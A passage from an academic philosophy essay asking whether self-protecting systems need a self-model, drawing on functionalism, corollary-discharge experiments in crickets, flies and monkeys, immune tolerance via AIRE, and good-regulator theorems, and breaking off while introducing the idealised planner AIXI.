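P(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ exp(−γG(π′)),

where the sum runs over all the available courses π′. G is the expected free energy of a course, which is low when the course is likely to bring about the states the system needs and to reduce its uncertainty. γ is the system's confidence in its own model of action.

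Suppose G is 1 for jumping the gully and 2 for taking the long way round. With γ at 2, the probability that the goat jumps is 88 per cent. If a run of bad landings lowers γ to 0.2, the probability falls to 55 per cent, and the goat has almost no preference. Information about its sore leg can also raise G for the jump. If it rises to 3 while γ stays at 2, the probability of jumping is only 12 per cent.

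### When "not idle" becomes true by definition

Step 3 may make the argument trivial. If a state has to help control self-protective behaviour in order to count as a self-representation, then idle self-representations are ruled out by definition, not by any fact about goats or people. Someone who doubts that our inner narrative steers our behaviour can reply that the narrative isn't a self-representation in this sense, which leaves open whether it does any functional work.

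The functionalist can answer that definitions by role are common and useful. "Whatever carries oxygen in the blood" describes a role, and researchers had to discover that haemoglobin fills it. Step 3 could likewise describe a role and leave research to identify what fills it. That is reasonable, but it weakens step 4, which now establishes only that something fills the role. It might be a body map, a set of beliefs containing "I", or scattered circuits that nobody would have thought to call a self-model.

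Too many things may also fill the functional role. Artiga (2026) describes a dispute over whether mere detectors are representations. A detector is a mechanism triggered by a very specific stimulus, with a particular downstream effect. Liberal philosophers allow that detectors can represent, others demand something more sophisticated, and opponents of representation in general complain that liberal definitions make the notion trivial.

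Kippenberger, Kleemann and colleagues (2017), in *Acting without Central Agent*, unintentionally support this complaint. They note that secreting cells lose volume and later regain it, and suggest that the cells measure their own size and adjust it to a set value, perhaps by means of a self-model. They also speculate that a tumour cell has a faulty self-model. But the float valve in a toilet cistern also restores a volume to a set value, so if that is enough for a self-model, the valve has one too.

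The confidence estimate in the allostatic control model raises a similar worry. A goat will reduce error more slowly than it expected if its legs are weak or the ledge is icy. A monitor that registers only the slowdown carries information about how well the goat is suited to the mountain, but doesn't identify the goat as the source of the trouble. The case for calling it a self-representation is stronger if the goat responds differently to the two problems, for instance by resting a weak leg and avoiding an icy ledge. Deane and colleagues include expectations about the system's own abilities in the self-model, which strengthens the case, but the confidence estimate alone would not be enough.

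The best fix is to replace step 3 with the weaker definition of a self-representation, which allows the system to use the representation for purposes other than self-protection. But step 4 then no longer follows.

### One part of the control structure or all of it

Step 2 also has a problem, because each response that depends on the goat's condition requires something that carries the relevant information, but one thing need not carry all of it. The goat could have one circuit for the soreness of its leg and another for its position on the slope, and no model of the whole goat. Metzinger's theory requires an integrated model. The need for flexible behaviour does not establish integration, so he needs separate evidence for it.

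Suppose the goat does have a single self-model. In the formula above, this model supplies γ and contributes to G. Facts about the wolf and the gully also contribute to G, and the rule that turns these numbers into a choice is not a model of anything. The self-model is therefore one part of the control structure, much as the chart is on Ismael's ship. Metzinger's wording suggests this too. He describes the self-model as an instrument that the system activates to control its interactions, and an instrument is usually distinct from whatever uses it.

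Hohwy and Michael come closest to the strict identity in step 4. They say the self is the part of the brain's model involved in active inference. But much of what guides action isn't about the agent in any ordinary sense. A driver turns the wheel because she expects the road to bend left, and that expectation is about the road. If producing action is enough to make that expectation part of her self-model, the identity holds only because "self-model" has become another name for the control structure.

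Once the self-model is only a part, step 5 is too strong. The effect of removing it depends on the method, as in any ablation. Setting γ to zero makes the goat choose at random between the jump and the long way round. Fixing γ at 2 also removes the goat's estimate of its own control, because a constant carries no information, but its choices stay the same as long as 2 is the right value. The damage appears only when its jumps start to fail and its confidence doesn't drop.

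### Whether the content does any causing

A critic who thinks voltages and thresholds explain everything a robot does can say the same about neurons firing in a goat. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the worry with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have meaning, but the glass would break even if they had none. Similarly, suppose a pattern of firing in the goat's brain means that the goat can clear two metres, and that this pattern makes its legs extend. The muscles would apparently respond to the firing whatever it meant.

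Dretske's solution was to ask how the firing came to be connected to the muscles. While the goat was learning to jump, the pattern came to drive the legs because it occurred when the goat was able to clear two metres. On this account, the pattern's meaning helps to explain why the goat has this wiring, even though it doesn't explain why the muscles contract at a particular moment. That seems right about learning, but it gives the meaning no effect on what the goat does now. If the goat's legs weaken overnight, the same firing will still make it jump.

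Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that content plays a causal role in the present. When a representation resembles what it represents in structure, as a map resembles a town, they hold that the resemblance is causally relevant to the success of the system that uses it. On the interventionist account they rely on, one thing is causally relevant to another, roughly, if changing the first would change the second.

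Suppose a goat fleeing a wolf reaches a gully. If it represents itself as able to clear the gully, it jumps, landing safely if its legs are strong and falling if they are weak. If it represents itself as unable to clear the gully, it takes the long way round, which is sensible if its legs are weak but wastes its lead over the wolf if they are strong. The goat does as well as it can when its self-model matches its legs, and altering either one can change that match. The model's physical form may be enough to explain how the goat moves, but explaining why those movements protect it also requires describing how the model relates to its body.

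This is a good reply here because self-protection means keeping the system intact, not just contracting certain muscles. It less clearly favours self-models over simpler mechanisms. A pain signal protects a leg only while it tends to occur when something is damaging the leg, so correspondence with the body matters there too. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that structural representations differ from mere detectors, but the relevance of correspondence to success doesn't obviously distinguish the two.

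### What a part does now and why it evolved

Dretske's solution relies on history, as does Ruth Millikan's account of function, one of the two main accounts in philosophy. Millikan holds that in biological cases, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured parts of that kind in the past. The other main account, from Robert Cummins, defines a part's function as what it currently contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it.

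Something can have a function in Cummins's sense without having it in Millikan's. The sound of a heartbeat, for example, contributes to a clinic's capacity to diagnose heart disease, but it is only a by-product of pumping. Conversely, a heart too malformed to pump still has the function of pumping in Millikan's sense, but not in Cummins's.

The same goes for self-models. Suppose goats evolved a map of their bodies for grooming. A new predator then drives them onto broken ground, where they begin to use the map to judge gaps. The map now helps to protect them, although natural selection has not yet favoured it for doing so. Or suppose the map did evolve for judging gaps, but one goat is born with no connection between the map and its legs. The map does nothing to protect this goat, even though it has a self-protective function in Millikan's sense.

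Metzinger attributes both kinds of function to the self-model. He characterises it by its present causal role, and he also describes it as a weapon that evolution refined in a cognitive arms race. An experimenter can test the present role by altering or removing the model. The evolutionary claim requires evidence that ancestors with better self-models left more descendants because of them, which no experiment on a single living animal can provide. The functionalist argument is about present control, so it needs Cummins's notion of function. Ismael's appeal to the frugality of evolution bears more directly on Millikan's notion, and it supports a claim about present control only if the circumstances that favoured self-models have lasted.

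### A self without machinery of its own

In *The Me-File* (2021), the psychologist Bernhard Hommel argues that theorists have made the self seem more special than it is. He thinks people represent themselves as they represent anything else, by binding codes for the features they perceive into a file. A woman out jogging might have a file that includes running, being athletic, being short and being happy. Deciding whether a hand is one's own is like deciding whether a tail belongs to a dog: it probably does if it stays close to the dog and moves when the dog moves. The sense of having caused something depends on comparing an intended effect with the actual one, as even a central heating system does. Hommel concludes that there is no need for a dedicated self-mechanism.

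This conclusion is compatible with a functional role for self-representation. The navigator on Ismael's ship can mark the ship and a rock with the same pencil and still have a special use for the ship's mark. In Hommel's account, the Me-file affects behaviour. He suggests that a person who commits herself to a goal merges it with her Me-file. Feedback from her body keeps the file active while she is awake, and the goal stays active with it. This would explain why people find it hard to drop goals they have committed to. Hommel explains in the same way why people respond faster to an arbitrary symbol after an experimenter tells them that it represents them.

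This gives the functionalist only limited support. On Hommel's account, the goal persists because the Me-file is constantly active, so any other file that was always active would presumably preserve it equally well. The Me-file stays active because no other object supplies such steady feedback as oneself. Hommel's view also makes removal experiments harder to interpret. If the same machinery binds features into representations of dogs and of oneself, damaging it will disrupt both, so an experimenter would have to change the contents of the Me-file while leaving the machinery intact.

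Another psychologist, J. Scott Jordan, objects to the picture of the self as a mediator that receives perceptions and then causes actions. Findings in social psychology have led some cognitive scientists to conclude that a self of this kind is an epiphenomenon, something that has causes but no effects. Jordan proposes an alternative he calls event control. Perception and action planning share neural resources, so he treats them as aspects of a single system that specifies distant events in advance and detects them. For a goat, such an event might be standing on the far side of a gully. This system is coupled to the systems that control the limbs, and in Jordan's view it constrains them without causing what they do. On this account, "self" is a useful name for regularities in the whole arrangement, not for a separate cause.

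On the interventionist account, if changing the specified event would change how the legs move, the specification is causally relevant to the movement, even if one prefers to call it a constraint. A functionalist can therefore accept most of Jordan's proposal and still say that representing oneself on the far side affects the movement. The proposal is a more serious problem for steps 2 and 4, because it describes no distinct structure between perception and action that an experimenter could remove.

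### The feeling of being someone

A self-model could control behaviour in a system that feels nothing. T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the work of the engine without influencing it. A critic could accept the functionalist argument and still hold that the felt sense of self, like the whistle, has no effect on what the system does.

Metzinger himself says that many machines already model themselves, and that a system-model is not yet a felt self. The experience of being someone arises when a system that meets the other conditions for consciousness has a self-model that it can't recognise as a model. He calls this property transparency and thinks it is useful because it saves computation and lets an organism treat what it represents as fact. But a simple robot with a body model also acts on the model without representing it as a model,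 and presumably feels nothing. So transparency may be useful without the feeling of being someone contributing anything.

Frith and Metzinger (2016), in *What's the Use of Consciousness?*, concede a lot to Huxley. In one experiment they describe, people walking on a treadmill were told to change their pace in a certain way when the treadmill's responsiveness changed. They did so correctly for about six seconds before they reported noticing anything. In another, skilled typists slowed down after their own errors but not after errors the experimenters had inserted, although they could not report which were which. The typists' result is especially relevant because it suggests that they distinguished their own actions from someone else's, and adjusted their behaviour accordingly, without being aware of the difference.

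Frith and Metzinger propose that conscious experience has a social function. On their account, someone who feels regret experiences herself as having been able to act otherwise, and because the feeling is painful and hard to disown, it brings her future behaviour into line with her group's norms. That is a plausible function for regret. However, they assume that consciousness persists because it gives an evolutionary advantage, and they reject the possibility of a creature that behaves exactly like a human without being conscious. A follower of Huxley would dispute both points and say that the brain processes underlying regret could change behaviour even if the person felt nothing.

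The functionalist's remaining option is to identify the feeling with a functional state. Deane and colleagues describe feelings such as frustration as the way a system's sensitivity to its own rate of error reduction shows up in experience. If the violin student's frustration just is that sensitivity at work, it has all of the sensitivity's effects, including her switch to an easier piece. If the sensitivity instead produces the frustration as something separate, we still don't know what the frustration itself contributes. The five-step argument can't decide between these options, because it shows at most that some state plays the role, and the critic asks whether the feeling is that state.

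## Self-protection without a self-representation

A hungry lobster does not eat itself, and Dennett treats this restraint as the most primitive kind of selfhood. In his account, biology begins with self-preservation, and anything that preserves itself has to draw a boundary between itself and the rest of the world, because effort spent preserving the rest is wasted. A piece of granite has edges, but nothing works to defend them. A lobster hiding behind a rock is defending its boundary, and so would a fairly simple robot be if it retreated from danger, looked for shelter and recharged itself.

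Dennett describes the lobster's self as an organisation that tends to distinguish, control and preserve some portion of the world, not as a part of the lobster. His first approximation of the self's boundary is "You are what you control and care for." The boundary can therefore move. A hermit crab's borrowed shell comes inside it when the crab moves in, and Dennett also includes the beaver's dam.

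An observer could trace this boundary by watching what the animal defends, but that doesn't mean the animal represents it. Suppose a lobster's shell carries a chemical, and the lobster refuses any food that tastes of it. The lobster will never eat its own claws, but it will also starve beside fish smeared with the chemical, because its taste receptors carry information about the chemical and not about where its body ends. Dennett allows that a hermit crab's design "tacitly represents" the crab as having a shell, but only in a very weak sense. That sense doesn't help here, because a key's shape implies a lock in much the same way. If a boundary is only implied, an experimenter can't remove it without removing the behaviour itself.

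People also act on a boundary that their beliefs about themselves do not control. Dennett takes an example from the psychologist Paul Rozin's research on disgust. People swallow their own saliva all day, but the idea of spitting into a clean glass and drinking it revolts them, even though they know the saliva is theirs.

### A reflex and a feedback loop

The escape reflex of the crayfish shows that a fixed response can move an animal away from a blow. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes the circuit. A blow to the rear excites touch-sensitive neurons, which excite a second layer of neurons, which excite the lateral giant fibres. These fibres trigger a tail flip that throws the crayfish upward. A blow to the front excites the medial giant fibres instead, and the crayfish shoots backward.

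The crayfish jumps in a direction that suits the place of the blow because of how its nerves are wired, without consulting a plan of its body. Philosophers who think detectors can represent would still say that a lateral fibre's firing represents a blow to the rear. That representation can leave out whose rear it is, as the Z-landers leave out where it is raining, because the fibre connects the animal's skin to its own tail.

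A reflex responds once, whereas a feedback loop keeps measuring and correcting. Suppose a robot's motor has a temperature sensor and a fan. Above 60 degrees, the fan removes heat at the rate

c = k(T − 60),

where T is the temperature and c is the cooling in degrees per minute. If k is 2 and the motor's work heats it by 10 degrees a minute, the temperature settles at 65, where cooling equals heating. If the work doubles, it settles at 70. Without the fan, the motor would now be gaining 20 degrees every minute.

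This loop looks more like self-representation, because the sensor reading carries information about the robot's state and the robot uses it to protect itself. However, the same circuit would protect a neighbouring machine equally well if someone moved the sensor and the fan to it. The reading represents a temperature, and it is the robot's own temperature only because of where the sensor is mounted. Calling this a minimal self-representation concedes little, since all it can do is set the speed of a fan.

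### Delayed threats, new threats and changed bodies

Feedback works badly when the measurement arrives late. Suppose a robot's motor burns out at 90 degrees, its temperature sensor runs ten seconds behind, and a switch cuts the power when the reading reaches 80. Under a heavy load that heats the motor by 2 degrees a second, the true temperature is already 100 when the switch trips. Lowering the threshold to 65 saves the motor by cutting the power at 85. But under a light load that adds half a degree a second, the same threshold stops the robot at 70, 20 degrees below the burnout point, perhaps in the middle of a road.

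A better switch would add ten times the rate of rise to the reading and trip when the sum reaches 85. The motor would then stop at 85 under either load. The sum predicts the robot's own state from information about its sensor and its rate of heating, so the improvement comes from a very small first step towards a self-model.

Self-protection without a self-representation can also fail against new threats. Hairs on a cricket's cerci, two appendages at its rear, respond to the rush of air from an approaching predator and trigger an escape. A sticky trap moves no air, so it would not trigger this response. A self-representation wouldn't save the cricket either, unless the cricket also had some information about traps. Knowing its own body helps an animal when the new thing is how its body relates to its surroundings, such as when it reaches a gap of unfamiliar width.

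Fixed responses also fail when the right action depends on the system's condition, although simple wiring can handle some of these cases. The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* normally withdraws from a vigorous touch to the veil around its mouth, but when food is also present, it feeds instead. Fukutomi and Carlson report that researchers traced this to a pair of neurons that carry a signal from the feeding circuit and inhibit the neuron that commands withdrawal. One inhibitory connection is therefore enough to make the slug's response depend on what it is doing.

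That connection covers only feeding. If an injury made withdrawal dangerous, the slug would need another connection, which evolution or learning would have to supply first. A legged robot can lose or bend any of its legs, and its makers can't wire in a response to every kind of damage beforehand.

### How the immune system spares the body

The immune system is a harder case because it has to tell the body's own proteins from foreign ones. Dennett compares antibodies to an army with no generals and no description of the enemy. He says antibodies represent their targets only as a million locks represent the keys that open them. This describes how the system recognises an intruder, but not how it comes to spare the body.

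T cells, one of the main kinds of immune cell, have receptors of very many shapes, made largely at random, so some fit the body's own proteins. The thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, removes many of the T cells with such receptors before they can reach the organs they would attack. To do this, it makes proteins that otherwise belong to other organs, such as the pancreas. A protein called AIRE, the product of the autoimmune regulator gene, switches on the production of many of these proteins in certain thymus cells. Those cells and their neighbours display pieces of the proteins to immature T cells, and many of the T cells that react strongly die. Perniola (2012), in *Expression of the Autoimmune Regulator Gene*, calls this the main form of central tolerance, the tolerance that the immune system acquires before its cells go into circulation.

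People who inherit two defective copies of the AIRE gene usually develop a rare disease, autoimmune polyendocrine syndrome type 1. *B Cells and Autoantibodies in AIRE Deficiency* estimates that it affects about one in 100,000 people. Its three typical signs are failure of the parathyroid glands, failure of the outer adrenal glands and persistent thrush, a fungal infection. Many patients also develop other autoimmune conditions, such as type 1 diabetes or hair loss. According to *The Many Faces of Aire in Central Tolerance*, the thrush may be connected with antibodies that patients make against two of their own immune signalling proteins. If so, the immune system's failure to spare the body also weakens its defence against infection.

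Experiments on mice link the defect to the thymus more directly. *The Many Faces of Aire in Central Tolerance* describes mice engineered so that most of their T cells recognised a protein from hens' eggs. Researchers crossed them with mice that made this protein under the control of an insulin gene's promoter, so that the egg protein became one of the body's own proteins. Such crosses provide strong evidence that without Aire the thymus fails to remove T cells that react to the body's proteins. However, mice that lack Aire have a milder disease than human patients.

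Patients born with the defect are an imperfect matched control because they may lack more than the display. *Autoimmunity in Primary Immunodeficiency Disorders* notes that AIRE also promotes the production of regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells. The display is also only part of what controls self-reactive cells in healthy people. Some of these cells always escape from the thymus, and *The contribution of thymic tolerance to central nervous system autoimmunity* describes how mechanisms elsewhere usually silence or suppress them.

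### Representation or selection

There is a good argument that the thymus represents the body. The selection process uses insulin made in the thymus as a stand-in for the insulin of the pancreas, not to regulate blood sugar. This description also explains why, when the thymus fails to display a protein, cells that attack the organ containing that protein are more likely to survive.

However, the display in the thymus carries information about what this body is built to make, and very little about the body's present condition. Thymus cells can make pancreatic proteins because they have the same genes as pancreatic cells, so no information has to travel from the pancreas to the thymus. The display would stay the same if the pancreas were injured.

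A T cell also does not take a copy of the display with it when it leaves the thymus. The body's proteins have shaped the surviving population by determining which cells are missing from it. Similarly, the stones left on top of a gravel sieve carry information about the size of the holes without representing them, because anything smaller has fallen through.

The most reasonable answer separates how the defence is made from how it is used. While T cells mature, the display of the body's own proteins meets the conditions for a modest self-representation. Once the cells circulate, their behaviour is better described as the result of selection. The display improves the finished mechanism without being part of it, as did the self-model in which Kwiatkowski and colleagues' robots practised.

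### A copy of the command

An animal's own movements can trigger its defenses, a problem that neither selection nor a simple reflex solves. The crayfish's tail flip strongly stimulates the same touch-sensitive neurons that trigger it, so one escape could set off another. The crayfish prevents this with a corollary discharge, a signal from its motor circuit to its sensory pathway. During the flip, the signal inhibits the connection between the touch-sensitive neurons and the next layer of neurons. Fukutomi and Carlson write that this inhibition also keeps the reflex from weakening through habituation to the animal's own movements.

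Inhibition is the simplest form of the mechanism. A more exact form subtracts the expected effect of a movement and leaves everything else. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed this in 1950 after experiments on blowflies. A fly that sees its surroundings drift to the left turns left to follow them, which keeps the image steady. But when a fly turns left of its own accord, it sees its surroundings drift to the right and doesn't turn back to follow them.

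Count leftward motion as positive. If the fly turns at speed v while the surroundings move at speed e, the image moves across its eye at e − v. A copy of the turning command supplies the expected effect, −v. Subtracting it gives

(e − v) − (−v) = e,

so the fly responds only to movement in the world. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the motion of the image. In still surroundings, a left turn now produced an image speed of +v, and the subtraction gave v − (−v) = 2v. The fly should therefore turn further left, and go on turning. It did circle continuously, whichever way it started. If the command had merely switched off the response to visual motion, rotating the head should not have had this effect.

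### Crickets that sing with one wing

A male cricket sings by rubbing his forewings together, and the sound reaches about 100 decibels. In *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket*, Poulet and Hedwig studied how his hearing copes with his own song. They injected a drug into the brain to start the singing and recorded from two neurons, AN1 and AN2, that carry sound information to the brain. AN1 responds best to the pitch of cricket song, while AN2 responds best to higher pitches and probably helps to detect bats during flight. The data came from 84 animals in three conditions. Some sang normally. Others had lost one forewing, so they made the singing movements without the sound. In the third group, the researchers had cut the relevant ganglia off from the body, and the nervous system produced the motor pattern of singing without moving the wings.

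With silent singers, outside sounds could be played during a chirp without the cricket's own song interfering. In six of them, AN1 answered imitation cricket song at 337 spikes a second between chirps and 97 during chirps, a fall of 71 per cent. AN2's response to high-pitched sound fell by about two thirds. The inhibition also appeared in the isolated nervous system, so feedback from the wings could not have produced it. It was strongest when AN1 would normally have responded to the cricket's own song.

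Poulet and Hedwig suggest that the inhibition keeps the neurons sensitive. After AN1 has fired strongly, it responds less to quieter sounds. When they played song at full volume to four resting crickets, AN1 fired 21 per cent fewer spikes in response to a quieter test sound, and its response recovered within a fifth of a second. The benefit to this neuron is therefore modest, and the inhibition also weakens responses to outside sounds that arrive during a chirp.

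In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, Poulet and Hedwig (2006) traced the inhibition to a single neuron. According to Fukutomi and Carlson, activating this neuron suppressed the auditory neurons, and silencing it during singing removed the inhibition. The neuron plays no part in producing the song. This makes for a very clean removal experiment, but Poulet and Hedwig measured neural firing and did not test whether a cricket without the signal would be more likely to miss a rival or be eaten.

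A similar signal acts on the cricket's escape system. Singing stirs the air around a male's wind-sensitive cerci, but this doesn't startle him, and he still responds to wind from outside. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that the neurons that trigger escape fired less in response to a puff of air when it coincided with the motor pattern of singing. They too recorded from crickets whose wings were not moving, so the cricket's own airflow could not have caused the reduction.

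### Two eye movements in the dark

A monkey's eyes can make several saccades, or rapid jumps to a new target, each second. A pathway runs from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to generate saccades, through the thalamus to the frontal cortex. In *A pathway in primate brain for internal monitoring of movements*, Sommer and Wurtz (2002) found that activity in this pathway reflects the coming saccade, and tested how silencing the pathway affects monkeys' behaviour.

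In the experiment, two targets flash briefly and disappear before the monkey moves its eyes. The monkey then has to look at each target's location in turn, in complete darkness. Suppose the first target is 10 degrees to the right of where the monkey is looking and the second is 10 degrees above the first. After the first eye movement, the correct second movement is straight up. But when the second target flashed, it was up and to the right of where the monkey was looking. If the monkey used that remembered position without allowing for its first movement, its eyes would land 10 degrees too far to the right.

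The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the relay in the thalamus. Single saccades stayed accurate and fast. *Brain Circuits for the Internal Monitoring of Movements* (Sommer and Wurtz, 2008) reports that second saccades shifted in the predicted direction, but by only 19 per cent of the shift that a complete loss of the signal would produce. In the example, that is an error of about 2 degrees.

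The loss was larger on individual trials. A monkey's first saccade lands a little short on some trials and a little long on others, and the second normally makes up for the difference. This compensation averaged 97 per cent before the injections and 39 per cent during 22 sessions of inactivation. During inactivation, if the first saccade fell 1 degree short, the second would thus correct for about 0.4 degrees.

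Both deficits appeared only when the first saccade went towards the side opposite the injection, which this part of the thalamus represents. Saccades in the other direction served as a control. Sommer and Wurtz (2004) report in *What the brain stem tells the frontal cortex. II* that the drug also affected reaction times and overall performance in both directions, so it did more than interrupt one signal. But a general disturbance would not explain the one-sided errors. The injections may have missed part of the pathway, or other pathways may carry similar signals, either of which could explain why so much accuracy survived.

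Damage to the human thalamus can have related effects. Ostendorf, Liebermann and Ploner (2013), in *A role of the human thalamus in predicting the perceptual consequences*, asked 14 stroke patients and 20 healthy people to judge which way a target had jumped while their eyes were moving. Six patients' judgments differed clearly between leftward and rightward eye movements. That fits the monkey results, though strokes are far less selective than injections.

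These experiments answer the removal question for one narrow skill and also bear on the identity question. The monkeys still chose and made single saccades without the signal. The signal improved the next movement but did not select the first, so it is only part of the control structure.

### The animal or its command

One can read the monkey's signal as "my eyes are moving 10 degrees right" or as "the command for a movement of 10 degrees right has gone out". Normally both are true, but when people with paralysed eye muscles try to move their eyes, only the second is. The nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described the disturbing visual experiences that result, which suggest that the brain adjusts vision for a movement that did not happen. The signal therefore comes from the command, even though the rest of the brain uses it as information about the eyes. Sommer and Wurtz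 hold the more specific view that a corollary discharge represents the state of the particular structure that sends it, such as the superior colliculus.

Some corollary discharges also carry learned predictions. Certain African fish emit electric pulses that would mask the faint electric fields they sense from their prey. Fukutomi and Carlson describe an experiment by the neuroscientist Curtis Bell on fish that could issue the command for a pulse but not emit one. Bell delivered an artificial pulse with each command. The sensory neurons responded strongly at first, but hardly at all after several minutes. When he stopped the artificial pulses, the neurons responded to the command alone, with a pattern that was roughly the inverse of their first response. They were still cancelling the expected pulse, and this error faded as the prediction adjusted. Because the signal can be wrong and then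 corrected, there is a good case that it represents something.

The fish's signal represents the sensory effect of one kind of action. It is a self-representation in the modest sense, because it carries information about the fish's own activity and the fish uses it to separate that activity from the world. It contains nothing about how large the fish is or whether it is hurt. The cricket's signal is simpler. It marks when the song command is active and reduces the cricket's hearing. The crickets that had lost a wing made no sound that could have dulled their hearing, but their nervous systems still suppressed it at every silent chirp.

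## What theorems about controllers and planners require

The crayfish, the cooled motor and the singing cricket protect themselves with little or no representation of themselves, but harder kinds of self-protection might still require a self-model. A proof could settle whether they do, and control theorists and AI researchers have proved several results of roughly the right form. Some are about controllers, which keep a quantity within bounds, and others are about planners, which choose actions by predicting their consequences.

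### Regulators as models

The best-known result comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps the entropy of the outcome as low as possible.

Suppose a greenhouse should stay at 20 degrees. Its regulator has to turn on the heater on cold days, do nothing on mild days, and open the vents on hot days. A perfect regulator's response is then a function of the weather, so anyone who sees open vents can tell that the day is hot. Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of a system when the system's states map to the regulator's states in this way.

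Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator has full information about the system's state and is no more complicated than it needs to be. Suppose drawing the blinds on a hot day cools the greenhouse as well as opening the vents does. A regulator could choose between them at random and still keep the greenhouse at 20 degrees, but the weather would no longer determine its response. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore establishes only that some good regulators are models, although its title claims that every good regulator must be one.

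The greenhouse regulator models the weather but not itself. If we treat an animal's brain as the regulator and its body as the system, the theorem, where it applies, requires the brain to model the body, which is closer to a self-model. But a very simple mapping meets this requirement. In the crayfish, the place of a blow determines the direction of the jump. That is a mapping from the state of the body to a response, although the circuit can't predict anything about the body.

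### Copying the source of a disturbance

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes the internal model principle as the rigorous result that plays a similar role in modern control theory. Roughly, a controller that perfectly cancels every disturbance of a certain kind must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

The motor with a fan is a simple example. Under a steady load it always settled somewhat above 60 degrees. An engineer can remove this error by adding a stored number m to the fan's rule:

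c = 2(T − 60) + m,

where c is the cooling and T the temperature, as before. The controller raises m while the motor is above 60 degrees and lowers it while the motor is below. The system comes to rest only when T is 60, and m then equals the rate at which the motor's work heats it.

Once the error is gone, m stays constant, as the load does. In this sense the controller contains a copy of the process that produces the load. If the load rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need a part that could oscillate at the same frequency.

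The classical proof covers linear systems whose equations do not change over time. It concerns controllers that eliminate the error in the long run, even if the system differs slightly from its description. According to Ruffini, no equally general result is available for nonlinear systems without further assumptions.

The principle requires a copy of whatever produces the disturbance. Here the disturbance is heat from the robot's own motor, so m carries information about the robot. But if sunlight supplied the same heat, m would have the same value and the fan would run at the same speed. The controller does not need to distinguish disturbances that come from inside the robot from those that come from outside. The principle also applies only to perfect regulation, which the robot does not need to protect its motor, because a motor that burns out at 90 degrees is safe enough at 70.

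### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks without any apparent model. Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to these agents too, because it uses a different notion of a model.

In their framework, an agent in state x takes an action, its environment changes from state y to a new state and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's own state then changes in response. An observer chooses a "good set" of pairs (x, y), the combinations that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent by the rule

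ψ(x) = all the environment states y for which (x, y) is in R.

Suppose frost damages a robot if it is outdoors at night. The robot has two states, "out" and "in", and a timer switches it between them every twelve hours, the same pace at which day and night alternate. If the robot starts outdoors in the daytime, it is always out by day and in by night, so R consists of the pairs (out, day) and (in, night). When the robot is out, ψ contains only "day", and an observer can say that the robot believes it is day. Twelve hours later the attributed belief changes to "night", as it would for a person who knew that night follows day. The definition refers to a set of suitable starting points because a robot that starts out of step with day and night will be outdoors every night.

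Under the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently and according to which its goal is always met. The proof covers complex agents and agents that can't observe everything about their environment, but it is limited to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

A doorstop qualifies, but it has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would track what the detective really knows. The robot with the timer falls somewhere between. Its state carries information about the time of day and determines where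 it goes, so there is a modest case that it represents the time.

In every such case the model is of the environment, even if the good set concerns only the agent's own condition, such as its body temperature. Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that whatever regulates itself well must have a model of its environment. Anyone hoping to prove that self-protection requires a self-model wants nearly the opposite result.

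Whether the attributed beliefs include a self-model can depend on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment. Virgo and colleagues allow the environment's state to include the agent's position, so some of the attributed beliefs may be about where the agent is. If an observer counted only the robot's processor as the agent and treated its legs as part of the environment, the beliefs attributed under the theorem would include beliefs about the legs. The robot behaves the same wherever the observer draws the boundary, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether the robot needs a self-model.

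### A model as shared information

Ruffini's version tries to measure how much of a model a regulator has. It uses K(x), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. A regulator does well if the record of what it regulates has a lower K with the regulator on than with it off. If the shortest program that prints a greenhouse's temperature record is 500 bits long with the regulator off and 100 bits long with it on, the gap, Δ, is 400 bits.

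Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as programs too, and defines the information they share as

M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

the number of bits saved by describing the two together. In his sense, a regulator contains a model of the world if M is greater than zero. The theorem then puts an upper limit on how probable a particular world and regulator are, given the record:

P(W, R) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ),

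where C is a constant. The probabilities come from a prior that favours short programs. With Δ at 400, a pair that shares 390 bits has a limit about a thousand times lower than a pair that shares 400.

Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, every successful regulator can be said to have a model, however trivial. Under this one, a regulator can succeed without sharing information with the system it regulates, but this is improbable. Suppose a machine prints a complicated string of digits unless someone holds down a switch, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that always holds down the switch has a large Δ and shares almost no information with the machine. Such a pair is unlikely under the prior, but anyone could build one.

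Shared information is also symmetrical, so if the regulator contains a model of the world in this sense, the world equally contains a model of the regulator. Shared information therefore can't be enough for representation, which requires one side to use the information it carries about the other. M again relates the regulator to the world, not to itself.

### A planner outside its world

A thermostat may be the wrong kind of system to examine because it does not plan ahead. A planner has to foresee how its actions will affect it, which seems to require a self-model. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised planner, is a good test of that requirement because it plans as thoroughly as possible but has no model of itself as part of the world.

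AIXI acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. It considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives shorter programs more weight. After each observation it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted its experience well. It then looks for the plan π that makes

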